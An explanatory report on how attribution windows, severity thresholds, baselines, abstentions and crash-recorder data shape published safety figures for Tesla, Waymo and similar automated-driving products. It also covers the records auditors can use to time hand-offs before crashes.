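# Auditing vendor safety statistics for hidden disengagements and abstentions

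## How a hand-off or an abstention drops out of a safety figure

Regulators, insurers and hospitals rely on the figures that vendors publish on how often their driver assistance, robotaxis or software for reading medical scans fail. A product can look safer than it is if these figures leave out failures in cases that involved a hand-off or an abstention. A hand-off, or disengagement, is the moment when control passes from the automated system to a human, whichever of them caused it. If a car returns control to its driver two seconds before a crash, the vendor may not count the crash as a failure of the system. An abstention is a case in which an AI product gives no answer, returns "uncertain" or passes the case to a human. If a diagnostic program returns "uncertain" for a scan it would have misread, the vendor may not count that scan as an error.

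### Driving automation and crash rates

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, starting at Level 0 for no automation. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but the human remains the driver and must supervise throughout. A system at Levels 3 to 5 performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions, and is called an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 system can still prompt the human to take over, while Levels 4 and 5 need no human on standby. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking because it intervenes only for an instant, so a car can brake hard by itself while the human is still the driver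 under the standard.

At Level 2, hand-offs are routine. The driver decides when to switch the system on and off, and the system must disengage immediately when the driver wants control.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, meaning the miles, hours or cases over which they could have happened. Judging safety from that rate also requires a comparison group, usually human drivers. The crash counts, exposure and comparison data seldom come from one source. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes under its current Standing General Order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), but it does not collect fleet mileage with those reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and declines to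 turn it into a scorecard. Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that only a few operators publish their own mileage.

The comparison group also involves choices. Tesla estimates a US average from federal mileage totals and a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It then splits that average between highways and other roads using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet, so the outside benchmark depends partly on the company's data. Drivers also choose where to use a system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European approval, reports that highways made up 63% of the 2025 North American miles under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's Level 2 system, on its newer hardware, compared with 46% of the miles that people drove manually in Teslas with active safety features. Tesla separates its results by type of road,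 but acknowledges that it cannot adjust the fleet-wide results for traffic, weather or time of day.

The crashes and miles counted for any group have to cover the same places, roads and conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) takes this requirement from a checklist for studies of automated driving. A hand-off moments before the event makes the requirement harder to meet because it divides one drive between the system and the human.

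### The last seconds before a crash

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives typical times for the events before a Level 2 car hits a vehicle stopped in its lane on a highway. The times come from sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an earlier Level 2 system, struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In most of the sixteen, a collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking then acted in about half. On average, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before the first impact.

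The lead time is the time between a hand-off and the first impact. Here it averaged less than a second, after a long approach under automated control. But a record that stores only the system's status at impact would show "not engaged".

Drivers cause many hand-offs themselves, usually by braking or steering. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of real hand-offs from 364 drivers. Where the driver braked or steered, the action began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of the cases they analyzed, though the median gap was only 0.08 seconds. For a crash count, it matters more that the danger often peaks after the hand-off, in seconds logged as manual driving. Wang and Zhou measured this with time-to-collision, the seconds left before two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. Among 2,031 hand-offs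 in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after the hand-off than in the five seconds before in 78.5% of cases. When the driver braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the hand-off.

Some hand-offs are partial, and the driver may not notice them. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally canceled Tesla's automatic steering by putting pressure on the wheel, while cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. "Autopilot" in that document means steering and cruise control working together, so a log could correctly show "Autopilot off" while cruise control was still controlling the car's speed.

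Drivers sometimes make the opposite mistake and believe the system is on after they tried to activate it and the car refused. NHTSA's order counts the system as engaged in that case, but a log that holds only successful activations would not include the attempt.

### Products that decline to answer

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes an AI product that may abstain as first forming a preliminary prediction for each input. A second rule, which may take that prediction into account, then sets the probability of abstaining. The user sees the prediction only if the product does not abstain. A hidden prediction can therefore exist for every declined case, and if the vendor logs it, an auditor can later check whether it was right.

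Vendors can report the answered-only error rate, which is errors divided by the cases answered, with abstentions left out. This rate needs to be reported with coverage, the share of cases the product answers. Jang, who used a language model to code crash reports, similarly reports an accuracy of 0.979 for injury severity alongside the share of records behind that score, 23.5%. Neither the answered-only error rate nor coverage gives the full-coverage error rate, which is the rate the product would have if it had to answer every case. Choe and colleagues note that a product that abstains where it is weak scores better on the cases it answers than it would on all of them.

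### Informative censoring

Abstentions fall on hard cases by design, since the product declines where its confidence is low. Hand-offs cluster at hazards too. Wang and Zhou followed 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a hand-off. For each moment, they compared how fast the car was using up the remaining gap with the rate predicted by a model of human braking. Hand-offs were more likely the further the car exceeded the prediction. An excess of 0.01 per second was associated with about 20% higher odds of a hand-off in the next quarter-second, though this improved their forecasts only modestly. Plenty of hand-offs are also harmless, so counting every one as a failure would be as wrong as counting none. For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of their clips, after removing those with an unclear scene and those in which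 the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light.

Medical statisticians call this problem informative censoring. In a trial that follows patients until their cancer returns, some patients leave early. The researchers know only that such a patient had not relapsed by the day of leaving, so they call the record censored. Standard methods can handle censored records if patients who leave are as likely to relapse later as patients who stay, a condition set out in *Survival Analysis Part I*. When the reason for leaving is connected with the outcome, the censoring is informative and the methods give biased results. *Survival Analysis Part IV* gives the example of a patient who drops out because of ill health and who may, for the same reason, relapse sooner. If many such patients leave, the treatment looks better than it is. Similarly, a driving system that hands over control at the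 worst moments looks safer than it is.

*Survival Analysis Part IV* warns that informative censoring is hard to identify and its effect hard to assess. It suggests a crude check in which the analysis is run twice, once as if the doubtful patient left in good health and once as if the patient relapsed that day. An auditor can do the same with crashes that follow a hand-off, attributing none of them to the system in one run and all of them in the other. If the two results differ widely, the published figure depends heavily on how the vendor assigned those crashes. The timing of patients' departures is another clue, according to *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*, and the equivalent for a car is the lead times.

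The comparison with patients is limited because an auditor can't look up every missing outcome. A crash two seconds after a hand-off probably left some record. But if the driver braked and no crash followed, an auditor can only estimate whether one would have happened otherwise. Whether that estimate matters depends on the vendor's claim. If the vendor claims that cars with a supervised system crash less often, it may fairly leave out prevented crashes, because the driver is part of what the figure measures. Tesla argues along these lines, listing the driver's ability to take over among the things that make Full Self-Driving (Supervised) safe. However, the same figure cannot support a claim that the system would drive safely without supervision.

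### Five ways to omit a failure

The attribution window is the period before a crash in which the system must have been active for the crash to count against it. Tesla's window is five seconds, according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, and NHTSA's is thirty. If the system disengaged before the window began, the crash counts as manual driving. With a very long window, though, crashes caused by the human's own mistakes would count against the system.

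A high severity threshold removes crashes regardless of when they happen. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report, so counting only crashes with an airbag deployment leaves out most of them. The comparison can still be fair if the human figure uses the same threshold. Thresholds also differ between products. Under NHTSA's order, needing a tow truck is enough to make a crash reportable if it involves an ADS, but not if it involves a Level 2 system. A threshold can also make a vendor's record look worse. Jang counted 791 ADS crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's was, and attributes the difference to fleet operators recovering any vehicle that cannot resume driving by itself, even if it is undamaged.

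Data can also get lost. Tesla learns of many crashes through telemetry, the data a vehicle automatically sends to its maker. Sending it requires a cellular connection and an antenna that survives the impact. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry. Tesla may already have received the miles from the car's earlier trips, in which case the loss lowers the crash count more than the mileage.

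Exclusions can be large even when there are good reasons for them. In a review of 956 crashes with alleged Autopilot use, NHTSA set aside 377 because the evidence was indeterminate, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. Those 377 included 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. These exclusions make sense in a search for design defects, but a vendor that applied them to its crash rate, while still counting all the miles and excluding nothing from the human comparison figure, would make its system look safer than the evidence supports. Dropping "uncertain" results from an accuracy figure has a similar effect.

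Finally, a vendor can misassign miles or crashes between assisted and manual driving. Tesla's *Safety Score*, a rating of how customers drive, excludes assisted driving and the five seconds after it ends, so drivers are not blamed for situations the system created. A crash rate needs an equally explicit rule. If the miles before a hand-off count as assisted but the crash after it counts as manual, the assisted crash rate will be too low and the manual rate too high. Labeling errors cause similar distortions, and companies reporting to NHTSA have entered Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa.

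All of this, including the last-second abort itself, can happen without any intent to mislead. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in Streetsblog USA's *Fed. AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* that engineers normally let a car shut down functions that keep it moving, such as cruise control, a split second before a collision, while leaving emergency braking on.

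### The order of an audit

An auditor starts with the vendor's definitions of "engaged", "crash" and "mile", because nobody can check a count without them. The auditor then needs the underlying records, because the vendor has already applied its definitions to any summary table. These records include those of the event data recorder, which stores a car's speed, pedal, steering and similar data from the seconds around a crash. The auditor can use them to check how long before impact the hand-offs came and whether crashes cluster just outside the attribution window. The auditor next checks whether the vendor learned of every crash, because even reassuring lead times prove little if some crashes are missing.

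The auditor can then estimate what the system would have done without the hand-off or abstention. This estimate draws on all the earlier material and adds further assumptions. The auditor considers intent last. A gap in the figures may come from a broken antenna, a sensible design choice, or metric gaming, which improves a reported figure without improving safety. To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs to know how large the gap is, whom it favors, and what the vendor knew when it chose its rules.

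## Reading the definitions behind a published crash rate

In May 2026, Tesla's website claimed that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was seven times safer than the average US driver. Tesla executives had earlier said ten times, according to Reuters (2026). These numbers depend on which crashes Tesla counts against the system, how severe a crash has to be to count, and which drivers Tesla compares the system with. Tesla publishes enough of its method for outsiders to estimate how much some of these choices affect the result.

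### Two attribution windows

Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving if the system was active at impact or at any point in the five seconds before. The company's reason, which Koopman quotes, is that drivers need time to recognize a hazard and take control. So a crash still counts if the system gives up control one second before impact.

NHTSA's Standing General Order uses a longer period and a broader meaning of "engaged". A company must report a severe enough crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts, even if the car rejected or aborted the attempt.

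In its notice about renewing the order, NHTSA gives three reasons for the 30-second window. Passing control between human and machine takes time, drivers can be mistaken about whether the system is on (mode confusion), and a different window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

The two windows serve different purposes. NHTSA uses its window to look for possible defects, and it can investigate a report and find that the system had nothing to do with the crash. A published crash rate has no second step to remove crashes that drivers caused on their own after taking over.

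Five seconds is short, however, for a driver who has stopped paying attention. Koopman objects that people can take much longer to understand an unexpected danger and respond. Mode confusion can also last more than five seconds. A five-second rule could have missed up to 12 of the 55 crashes that NHTSA linked to accidentally canceled automated steering.

Either window would include a crash like the one in October 2021 involving a test vehicle from the automated-driving developer Pony.ai. A software error shut the system down, and the vehicle hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A rule that counted only crashes with the system engaged at impact would have excluded it.

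### One fleet under three rules

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles with a Level 2 system on and 100 million miles manually, and has 140 crashes. The system was active at impact in 20 of them. It handed control back to the driver up to one second before impact in 22, between one and five seconds before in 8, and between five and 30 seconds before in 10. The other 80 crashes happened on drives that were manual throughout.

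| A crash counts as assisted if the system was active | Assisted crashes | Manual crashes | Crashes per million assisted miles | Crashes per million manual miles | Assisted driving looks safer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at impact | 20 | 120 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| within 5 seconds before | 50 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| within 30 seconds before | 60 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |

Every row covers the same 140 fleet crashes in 200 million miles, whichever rule the vendor picks. An auditor can therefore check whether the assisted and manual crashes add up to 140. If they do not, the vendor has left some out.

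The factor changes so much because each moved crash lowers the assisted count and raises the manual count. Shrinking the window from 30 seconds to five moves ten crashes, so the assisted count falls from 60 to 50 and the manual count rises from 80 to 90, which gives a factor of 1.8. If the vendor had deleted those ten crashes instead, the comparison would be 80 to 50, a factor of 1.6. Moving all 40 crashes that followed a hand-off gives a factor of 6.0, while deleting them would give 4.0.

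The size of the second effect depends on the mileage. According to Tesla, people in North America in 2025 drove about 1.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving on its newer hardware and about 25 billion miles manually in Teslas with active safety features. With those totals, moving a crash from the assisted count to the manual count would lower the assisted rate about 13 times as much as it raised the manual rate. If the vendor compares its system with a national average, the moved crash barely affects the comparison rate. The window still matters in both cases because the assisted count falls.

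In the invented fleet, the last second matters most. A one-second window would restore 22 crashes to the assisted column, which would lower the factor from 6.0 to 2.3. A real fleet may differ, and an auditor can find out only from the lead times.

How the order treats failed attempts to switch the system on can change the result again. Suppose that in four of the 80 manual crashes, the driver had tried to switch it on in the 30 seconds before the crash, but it had not engaged. Those four would count as engaged under NHTSA's definition. The comparison would then be 64 to 76, and assisted driving would look safer by a factor of only 1.19.

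### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla counts a collision as major mostly when an airbag or another single-use safety device fires. For the US average, it needed a federal count of similar crashes and describes choosing among three databases. One covers police-reported crashes of all kinds, about 72% of which involved only property damage. Another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla chose the third, a sample of tow-away crashes, because it considered them closest in severity to its own major collisions.

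Many crashes that require a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag, so the US average includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars. The federal data Tesla used also recorded airbag deployments, so a like-for-like comparison was possible. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, made one for Reuters, and two other researchers checked it. The claimed factor of ten fell to about three. Benedetti did not conclude that the system was three times safer, because the method had other flaws.

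That calculation applied to an older claim that combined Full Self-Driving with Autopilot. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 but still compares crashes that deploy airbags with crashes that require a tow truck. Dividing the newer factor of seven by three gives a little over two, but this is only a rough guide because the revision also changed the mix of roads.

Tesla also counts crashes differently for the US average than for its own cars. It calculates the US average by dividing total US mileage by the number of vehicles involved in tow-away crashes, so a car that was driven home after a crash still counts toward the average if the other car needed a tow. A Tesla in the same position would usually not count as having had a major collision, provided its own airbags did not deploy.

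The claim about minor collisions has the same weakness. Tesla estimated the US average for minor collisions by multiplying the US average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas, rather than using a federal count. Any error in the major-collision average therefore carries over into the minor-collision average.

Some of the errors make Tesla look worse in the comparison. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police, so federal databases of police-reported crashes miss them. Tesla's own count does not depend on police reports because its cars detect collisions automatically.

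Critics have also compared different kinds of crashes. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles. Tesla's figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 over the same distance. Gioino also cites an estimate, attributed to NHTSA, of one crash every 500,000 miles, or 1.6 over that distance. The robotaxis' crash rate is therefore about four times the human rate using Tesla's figure and more than eight times using the other estimate.

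Both results probably exaggerate the difference. The 14 incidents included contacts at 1 and 2 miles per hour and a crash with a bus while the Tesla was standing still. For an automated driving system, the order requires a report of such bumps if the vehicle hits something and there is any property damage, or if another vehicle hits it and the expected damage is more than $1,000. Tesla counts a minor collision only when the airbag controller came close to firing. A human driver who nudged a post at 1 mile per hour would be unlikely to appear in either comparison figure.

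The order sets a higher reporting threshold for Level 2 systems. A crash is reportable if someone dies or goes to a hospital, if an airbag deploys in any vehicle involved, or if any of those vehicles strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. A tow-away alone was also enough until June 16, 2025, when that criterion was limited to automated driving systems. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crash Data* (2026), a vendor's blog post from September, still lists a tow among the criteria for Level 2. An auditor who relied on the old list would suspect companies of withholding reports they no longer have to file, and might mistake a fall in reports after June 2025 for an improvement in safety.

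### New cars and old cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Almost all manufacturers have added features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so a new car of any make should crash less often than the average one. A comparison with the whole US fleet therefore includes the benefits of these features in Full Self-Driving's apparent safety advantage.

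Koopman shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. By Tesla's figures, cars using Full Self-Driving covered 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 1.5 million, a factor of 5.9. Using manually driven Teslas with active safety features as the baseline, at 5 million miles per major collision, reduces the factor to 1.8. Vehicle age does not explain the whole drop, because the second comparison also applies the airbag threshold to both sides.

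Tesla's evidence for European regulators comes closer to isolating the effect of the car because both comparison groups are manually driven Teslas. On arterial roads, Full Self-Driving had 69% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas with active safety features and 90% fewer than Teslas without them, which are mostly early Model S and Model X cars. The comparison groups' collision rates were therefore 3.2 and 10 times that of Full Self-Driving, so using the older group triples the apparent advantage. On small local roads, their rates were 1.7 and 3.4 times as high.

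Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it addresses much of this criticism in its published method. The company calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, since all the cars report through the same telemetry, and says the US average merely reinforces the result. The fleet comparison answers the criticism about severity well and, if the comparison cars have active safety features, largely answers the one about vehicle age. The headline claim of seven times is therefore not Tesla's strongest evidence.

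The comparison within the fleet still has problems. The five-second window applies to it too. Reuters cites research showing that many drivers avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman adds that people who pay for Full Self-Driving may differ from other Tesla owners, and that the system reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. Driver avoidance and glare shutoffs would both shift difficult miles into the manual total.

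An auditor can estimate the effect of one such difference, the larger share of highway miles under Full Self-Driving (63% against 46%). Koopman calculates from Tesla's baseline that major collisions are 2.97 times as frequent per mile off highways as on them. Even if Full Self-Driving had no effect on collision rates on either type of road, it would look about 1.2 times safer in a figure that combined them. Tesla avoids this problem by reporting results separately for each road type. Other driving conditions may still differ, so the company tells regulators to read its results as associations rather than estimates of cause.

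*Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, September 2026) reports Tesla's figure of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles in Europe. That figure is comparable with the American factor of seven only if both use the same severity threshold and comparison group.

The dispute reached Congress in June 2026, when Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They criticized the comparison of airbag crashes with tow-away crashes, the comparison of new cars with the whole US fleet, the five-second window, and Tesla's reliance on telemetry that may miss severe crashes. They took the first three points from Reuters and supported the fourth with Tesla's own caveats and Koopman's article. The letter increased the pressure on NHTSA but contained no new measurements.

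### Fleets without a driver

The length of the attribution window matters much less for Waymo's robotaxis because they carry no driver who could take over just before a crash. Waymo's baseline is also closer to its own driving. According to Reuters, the company compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same markets, adjusts for the roads and neighborhoods they use, and applies the same severity measure to both. Waymo said in late 2025 that its cars had 79% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, a factor of 4.8. That is lower than Tesla's factor of seven, but it comes from a fairer comparison and describes cars with no driver to prevent crashes.

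People still help operate driverless fleets, and SAE's taxonomy separates remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in which a person does some or all of the driving from elsewhere. Only remote driving involves a hand-off, but an auditor should still ask how often remote staff help and whether any crash followed their advice, because the answers affect any claim about what the system can do alone.

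When a driverless car cannot handle a situation, it often stops. California now requires companies to report a "vehicle immobilization", which means that the car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane until a remote assistant advises it, and then continues by itself, does not count. A company could therefore report few immobilizations and still depend heavily on its remote staff.

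### California's disengagement reports

For years, California also required companies testing automated vehicles to report hand-offs directly. The rule defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate control. For vehicles without a driver, the second condition was that safety required that the technology be deactivated. Companies reported these events once a year, along with their causes and the miles driven in autonomous mode.

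Under that wording, a test driver who took over at the end of a shift had nothing to report. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. If the DMV's reading could differ from the rule's text, companies' readings could too, and two companies might have reported very different numbers for the same driving.

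Companies and others who commented on the new rules argued that the reports included too many routine events. The DMV agreed and concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The measure also penalized caution. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the first doubt would report more disengagements than one that let the car continue, even though taking over is safer. The reports covered only vehicles under testing permits, so a company could stop filing them for cars it had moved into commercial service.

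The DMV abolished the reports in rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. Companies must instead report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. They must also report immobilizations, total miles and, during testing, hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Companies must now report crashes under every type of permit.

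The new measure should contain fewer harmless events, but the company decides what counts as a malfunction. Suppose every component works as designed but the software misjudges a cyclist's path, so the test driver grabs the wheel. The company might classify this as a poor decision rather than a malfunction, and so not report the hand-off. Even if the driver braked hard on a fast enough road, the incident might not appear among the braking events, because those cover only braking in autonomous mode.

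### Questions to ask about a crash rate

An auditor who has only the published figure and the vendor's description of its method can begin with these questions:

- How long before the first impact does the attribution window start, and do failed attempts to switch the system on count?
- Do crashes outside the window go into the manual count, and do the assisted and manual counts add up to the fleet's total?
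- Does a crash have to involve an airbag, a tow truck or an injury, and does it matter which vehicle that happened to?
- Does the comparison group use the same severity threshold?
- How old are the comparison vehicles, and what safety features do they have?
- Are the roads and conditions similar, and who decided when to use the system?
- Which parts of the comparison figure did someone count, and which did the vendor estimate from its own fleet?
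- Did a definition or a reporting rule change during the period?
- Which people can intervene, including remote staff, and which of their interventions does the vendor count?

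## Getting the records of the final seconds

Only records of the individual crash, not a published crash rate, can show when a hand-off came or what caused it. Some of these records are in the car, some are on the manufacturer's servers, and a few belong to people who had a camera or phone nearby.

An on/off status is seldom enough. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed someone inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's first findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going faster than 70 mph on a 30 mph street. Investigators needed the pedal data as well, because a log with only "engaged" would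 have supported the driver's account, and one with only "overridden" would have left out that the driver had engaged the system earlier.

### The event data recorder

The US rule on event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, sets standards for the recorders that manufacturers choose to install, but does not require cars to have one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have a compliant recorder.

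Under the original standard, the recorder stores speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. The same timing applies to steering, engine speed, anti-lock braking and stability control if a manufacturer chooses to store them.

The rule does not require event data recorders to record the status of driver assistance. Some manufacturers record it voluntarily, but an ordinary recorder may show that someone pressed the brake one second before impact without showing whether the system was on or why it switched off. The NTSB told NHTSA that understanding crashes involving driver assistance would take more data than the rule requires. NHTSA replied that new data elements were outside the scope of that rulemaking.

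The 2024 rule extends the recording to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. Researchers at Virginia Tech had found that five-second recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. Recording 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in about 90% of the cases they studied. A 20-second recording would still not cover all of the 30-second window in NHTSA's Standing General Order.

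Manufacturers were to comply from September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed this. The longer recording is now required in 25% of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built from September 1, 2028, and the share rises each September to 50% in 2029, 75% in 2030 and 100% in 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. Auditors will therefore mostly find the shorter recording for years, although some manufacturers exceed the minimum. General Motors told NHTSA that its latest recorders store eight seconds. The delay may also have protected some useful data, because a manufacturers' association had warned that, with too little time to redesign, some companies might stop recording driver-assistance status to free up memory.

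The recorder keeps its data only if the crash is severe enough or an airbag or similar device fires. Otherwise it continuously overwrites the data. Minor collisions and collisions with pedestrians may therefore leave no record, so safety groups and insurers asked NHTSA to change the trigger. The recorder also needs enough backup power to finish writing if the crash cuts off the battery.

These units can still yield data after a crash and fire. After a Tesla crashed and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, police believed that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021) reported that the owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into that seat. NTSB (2021) later used the recorder and the damaged steering wheel to establish that both front seats were occupied at impact and that the car had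 reached 67 mph in the last five seconds. Investigators also took a similar car to the site to learn which assistance functions the driver could have used. They could switch on cruise control, but automated steering was unavailable. The test didn't show which functions were on during the crash.

The main advantage of this recorder for an outside auditor is that they can get its data with the owner's consent and without the vendor's cooperation. US law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and manufacturers must make a download tool commercially available. Europe goes further by requiring a recorder in all new cars and vans, with 23 mandatory types of pre-crash data, under UN Regulation 160.

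### Recorders of who was driving

Another device, the data storage system for automated driving, is meant to show whether the human or the machine had control. NHTSA describes its contents as timestamped flags. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires such a system, and China has a national standard for these systems, GB 44497-2024.

A flag marks a change, so the precision of its timestamp matters more than a sampling rate. If the timestamps are in whole seconds, a hand-off and a collision in the same second may appear simultaneous. An auditor also can't tell from a flag why the human took over unless the recorder stores a reason with it. Before relying on such a recorder, an auditor should check the applicable standard to see which events the recorder flags, whether it stores reasons, and how long it keeps entries.

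Many crashes will have no such record because these recorders are designed for automated driving systems, and most cars with driver assistance are Level 2. In May 2026, NHTSA declined a request to adopt an engineering standard for the recorders, again because it was outside the scope of the rulemaking. The agency is taking part in UN work on a global regulation that may include them.

### The maker's telemetry and video

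The maker's own data can be much richer. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that within about three minutes of a fatal crash in 2019, a Tesla Model S packed sensor video, event recorder data and messages from the car's internal network into a single file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Engineers can use such a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, to produce a video showing what the system detected, how it interpreted the scene and what it commanded the car to do. A record with the system's commands and the driver's inputs side by side is most likely to show whether the driver or the system ended automated control, and why.

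Part 563 does not govern these files, so the maker decides how often to sample each signal, how much to save and when to delete it. A software update can change those choices. The maker also controls access to the files, although the car may hold another copy. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman describes a small memory card inside a Tesla's main computer that can hold data going back to the day of purchase. The format is proprietary, and he calls extracting the data "super painful".

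### Cameras and phones

Footage from dashcams, home security systems and roadside cameras can establish a car's path and the moment of impact. A camera filming at 30 frames a second captures images far more often than an event data recorder takes readings. But brake lights look the same whether the driver or the car is braking, so the footage will rarely show whether the system was on unless the camera also films the driver's display. A phone's records may show that the driver was using the phone. Its location data can help to check the car's speed, but is usually recorded too infrequently to time a hand-off. Many cameras record over old footage within days or weeks, so an auditor has to request it early.

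### When two clocks disagree

Combining these sources means comparing times from different clocks. Suppose the maker's log puts a hand-off 0.8 seconds before impact, and the event data recorder shows that the driver began braking 0.6 seconds before impact. If the log's clock is off by half a second relative to the recorder's, the hand-off happened either 1.3 seconds before impact or 0.3 seconds before, when the driver had already begun braking.

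| Log's clock | Hand-off before impact | Braking before impact | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.8 s | 0.6 s | Hand-off, then braking 0.2 s later |
| half a second fast | 1.3 s | 0.6 s | Hand-off, then braking 0.7 s later |
| half a second slow | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | Braking, then hand-off 0.3 s later |

If the clock is fast, it looks as if the system handed off control and the driver then reacted. If it is slow, the driver's braking probably switched the system off. If the clocks agree, the case is less clear, because 0.2 seconds is too short for the driver to have reacted to the hand-off. In all three cases, the crash would count under Tesla's five-second window, but a one-second window would exclude it if the hand-off came 1.3 seconds before impact.

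An auditor can estimate the error from an event that appears in both records. If the log shows braking 1.1 seconds before impact and the recorder shows it 0.6 seconds before, the log's clock is half a second slow, and the hand-off came 0.3 seconds before impact. The order of events is easier to establish if the log records both the braking and the hand-off, because an error in its clock shifts them equally. Even then, the log needs fine time steps, because the gaps Wang and Zhou measured between the driver's action and the disengagement were typically shorter than the tenth of a second between readings in the new US recorders.

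The older recorders are poorly suited to this correction because they take only two readings a second. The brake may be off in one reading and on in the next, with no record of when in that half-second the driver pressed it. The rule also allows timing errors, so a reading labeled one second before the crash can come from any time between 1.1 seconds before and the crash itself. Comparing the whole speed curve in both records is therefore better than relying on one brake signal. If some uncertainty remains, the auditor should report the lead time as a range, here 0.3 to 1.3 seconds.

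The records must also use the same definition of "impact". One system may record it at first contact and another when the airbag controller activates. If the car scraped a barrier before hitting something harder, the second method would make the lead time look longer than it was.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A court case in Florida depended partly on a record that Tesla said it did not have. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

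The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute over the data. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla found the forward camera's video and some diagnostic logs. It searched for the snapshot under the two identifiers it used to index such files, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent one. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had already produced all the log data it had.

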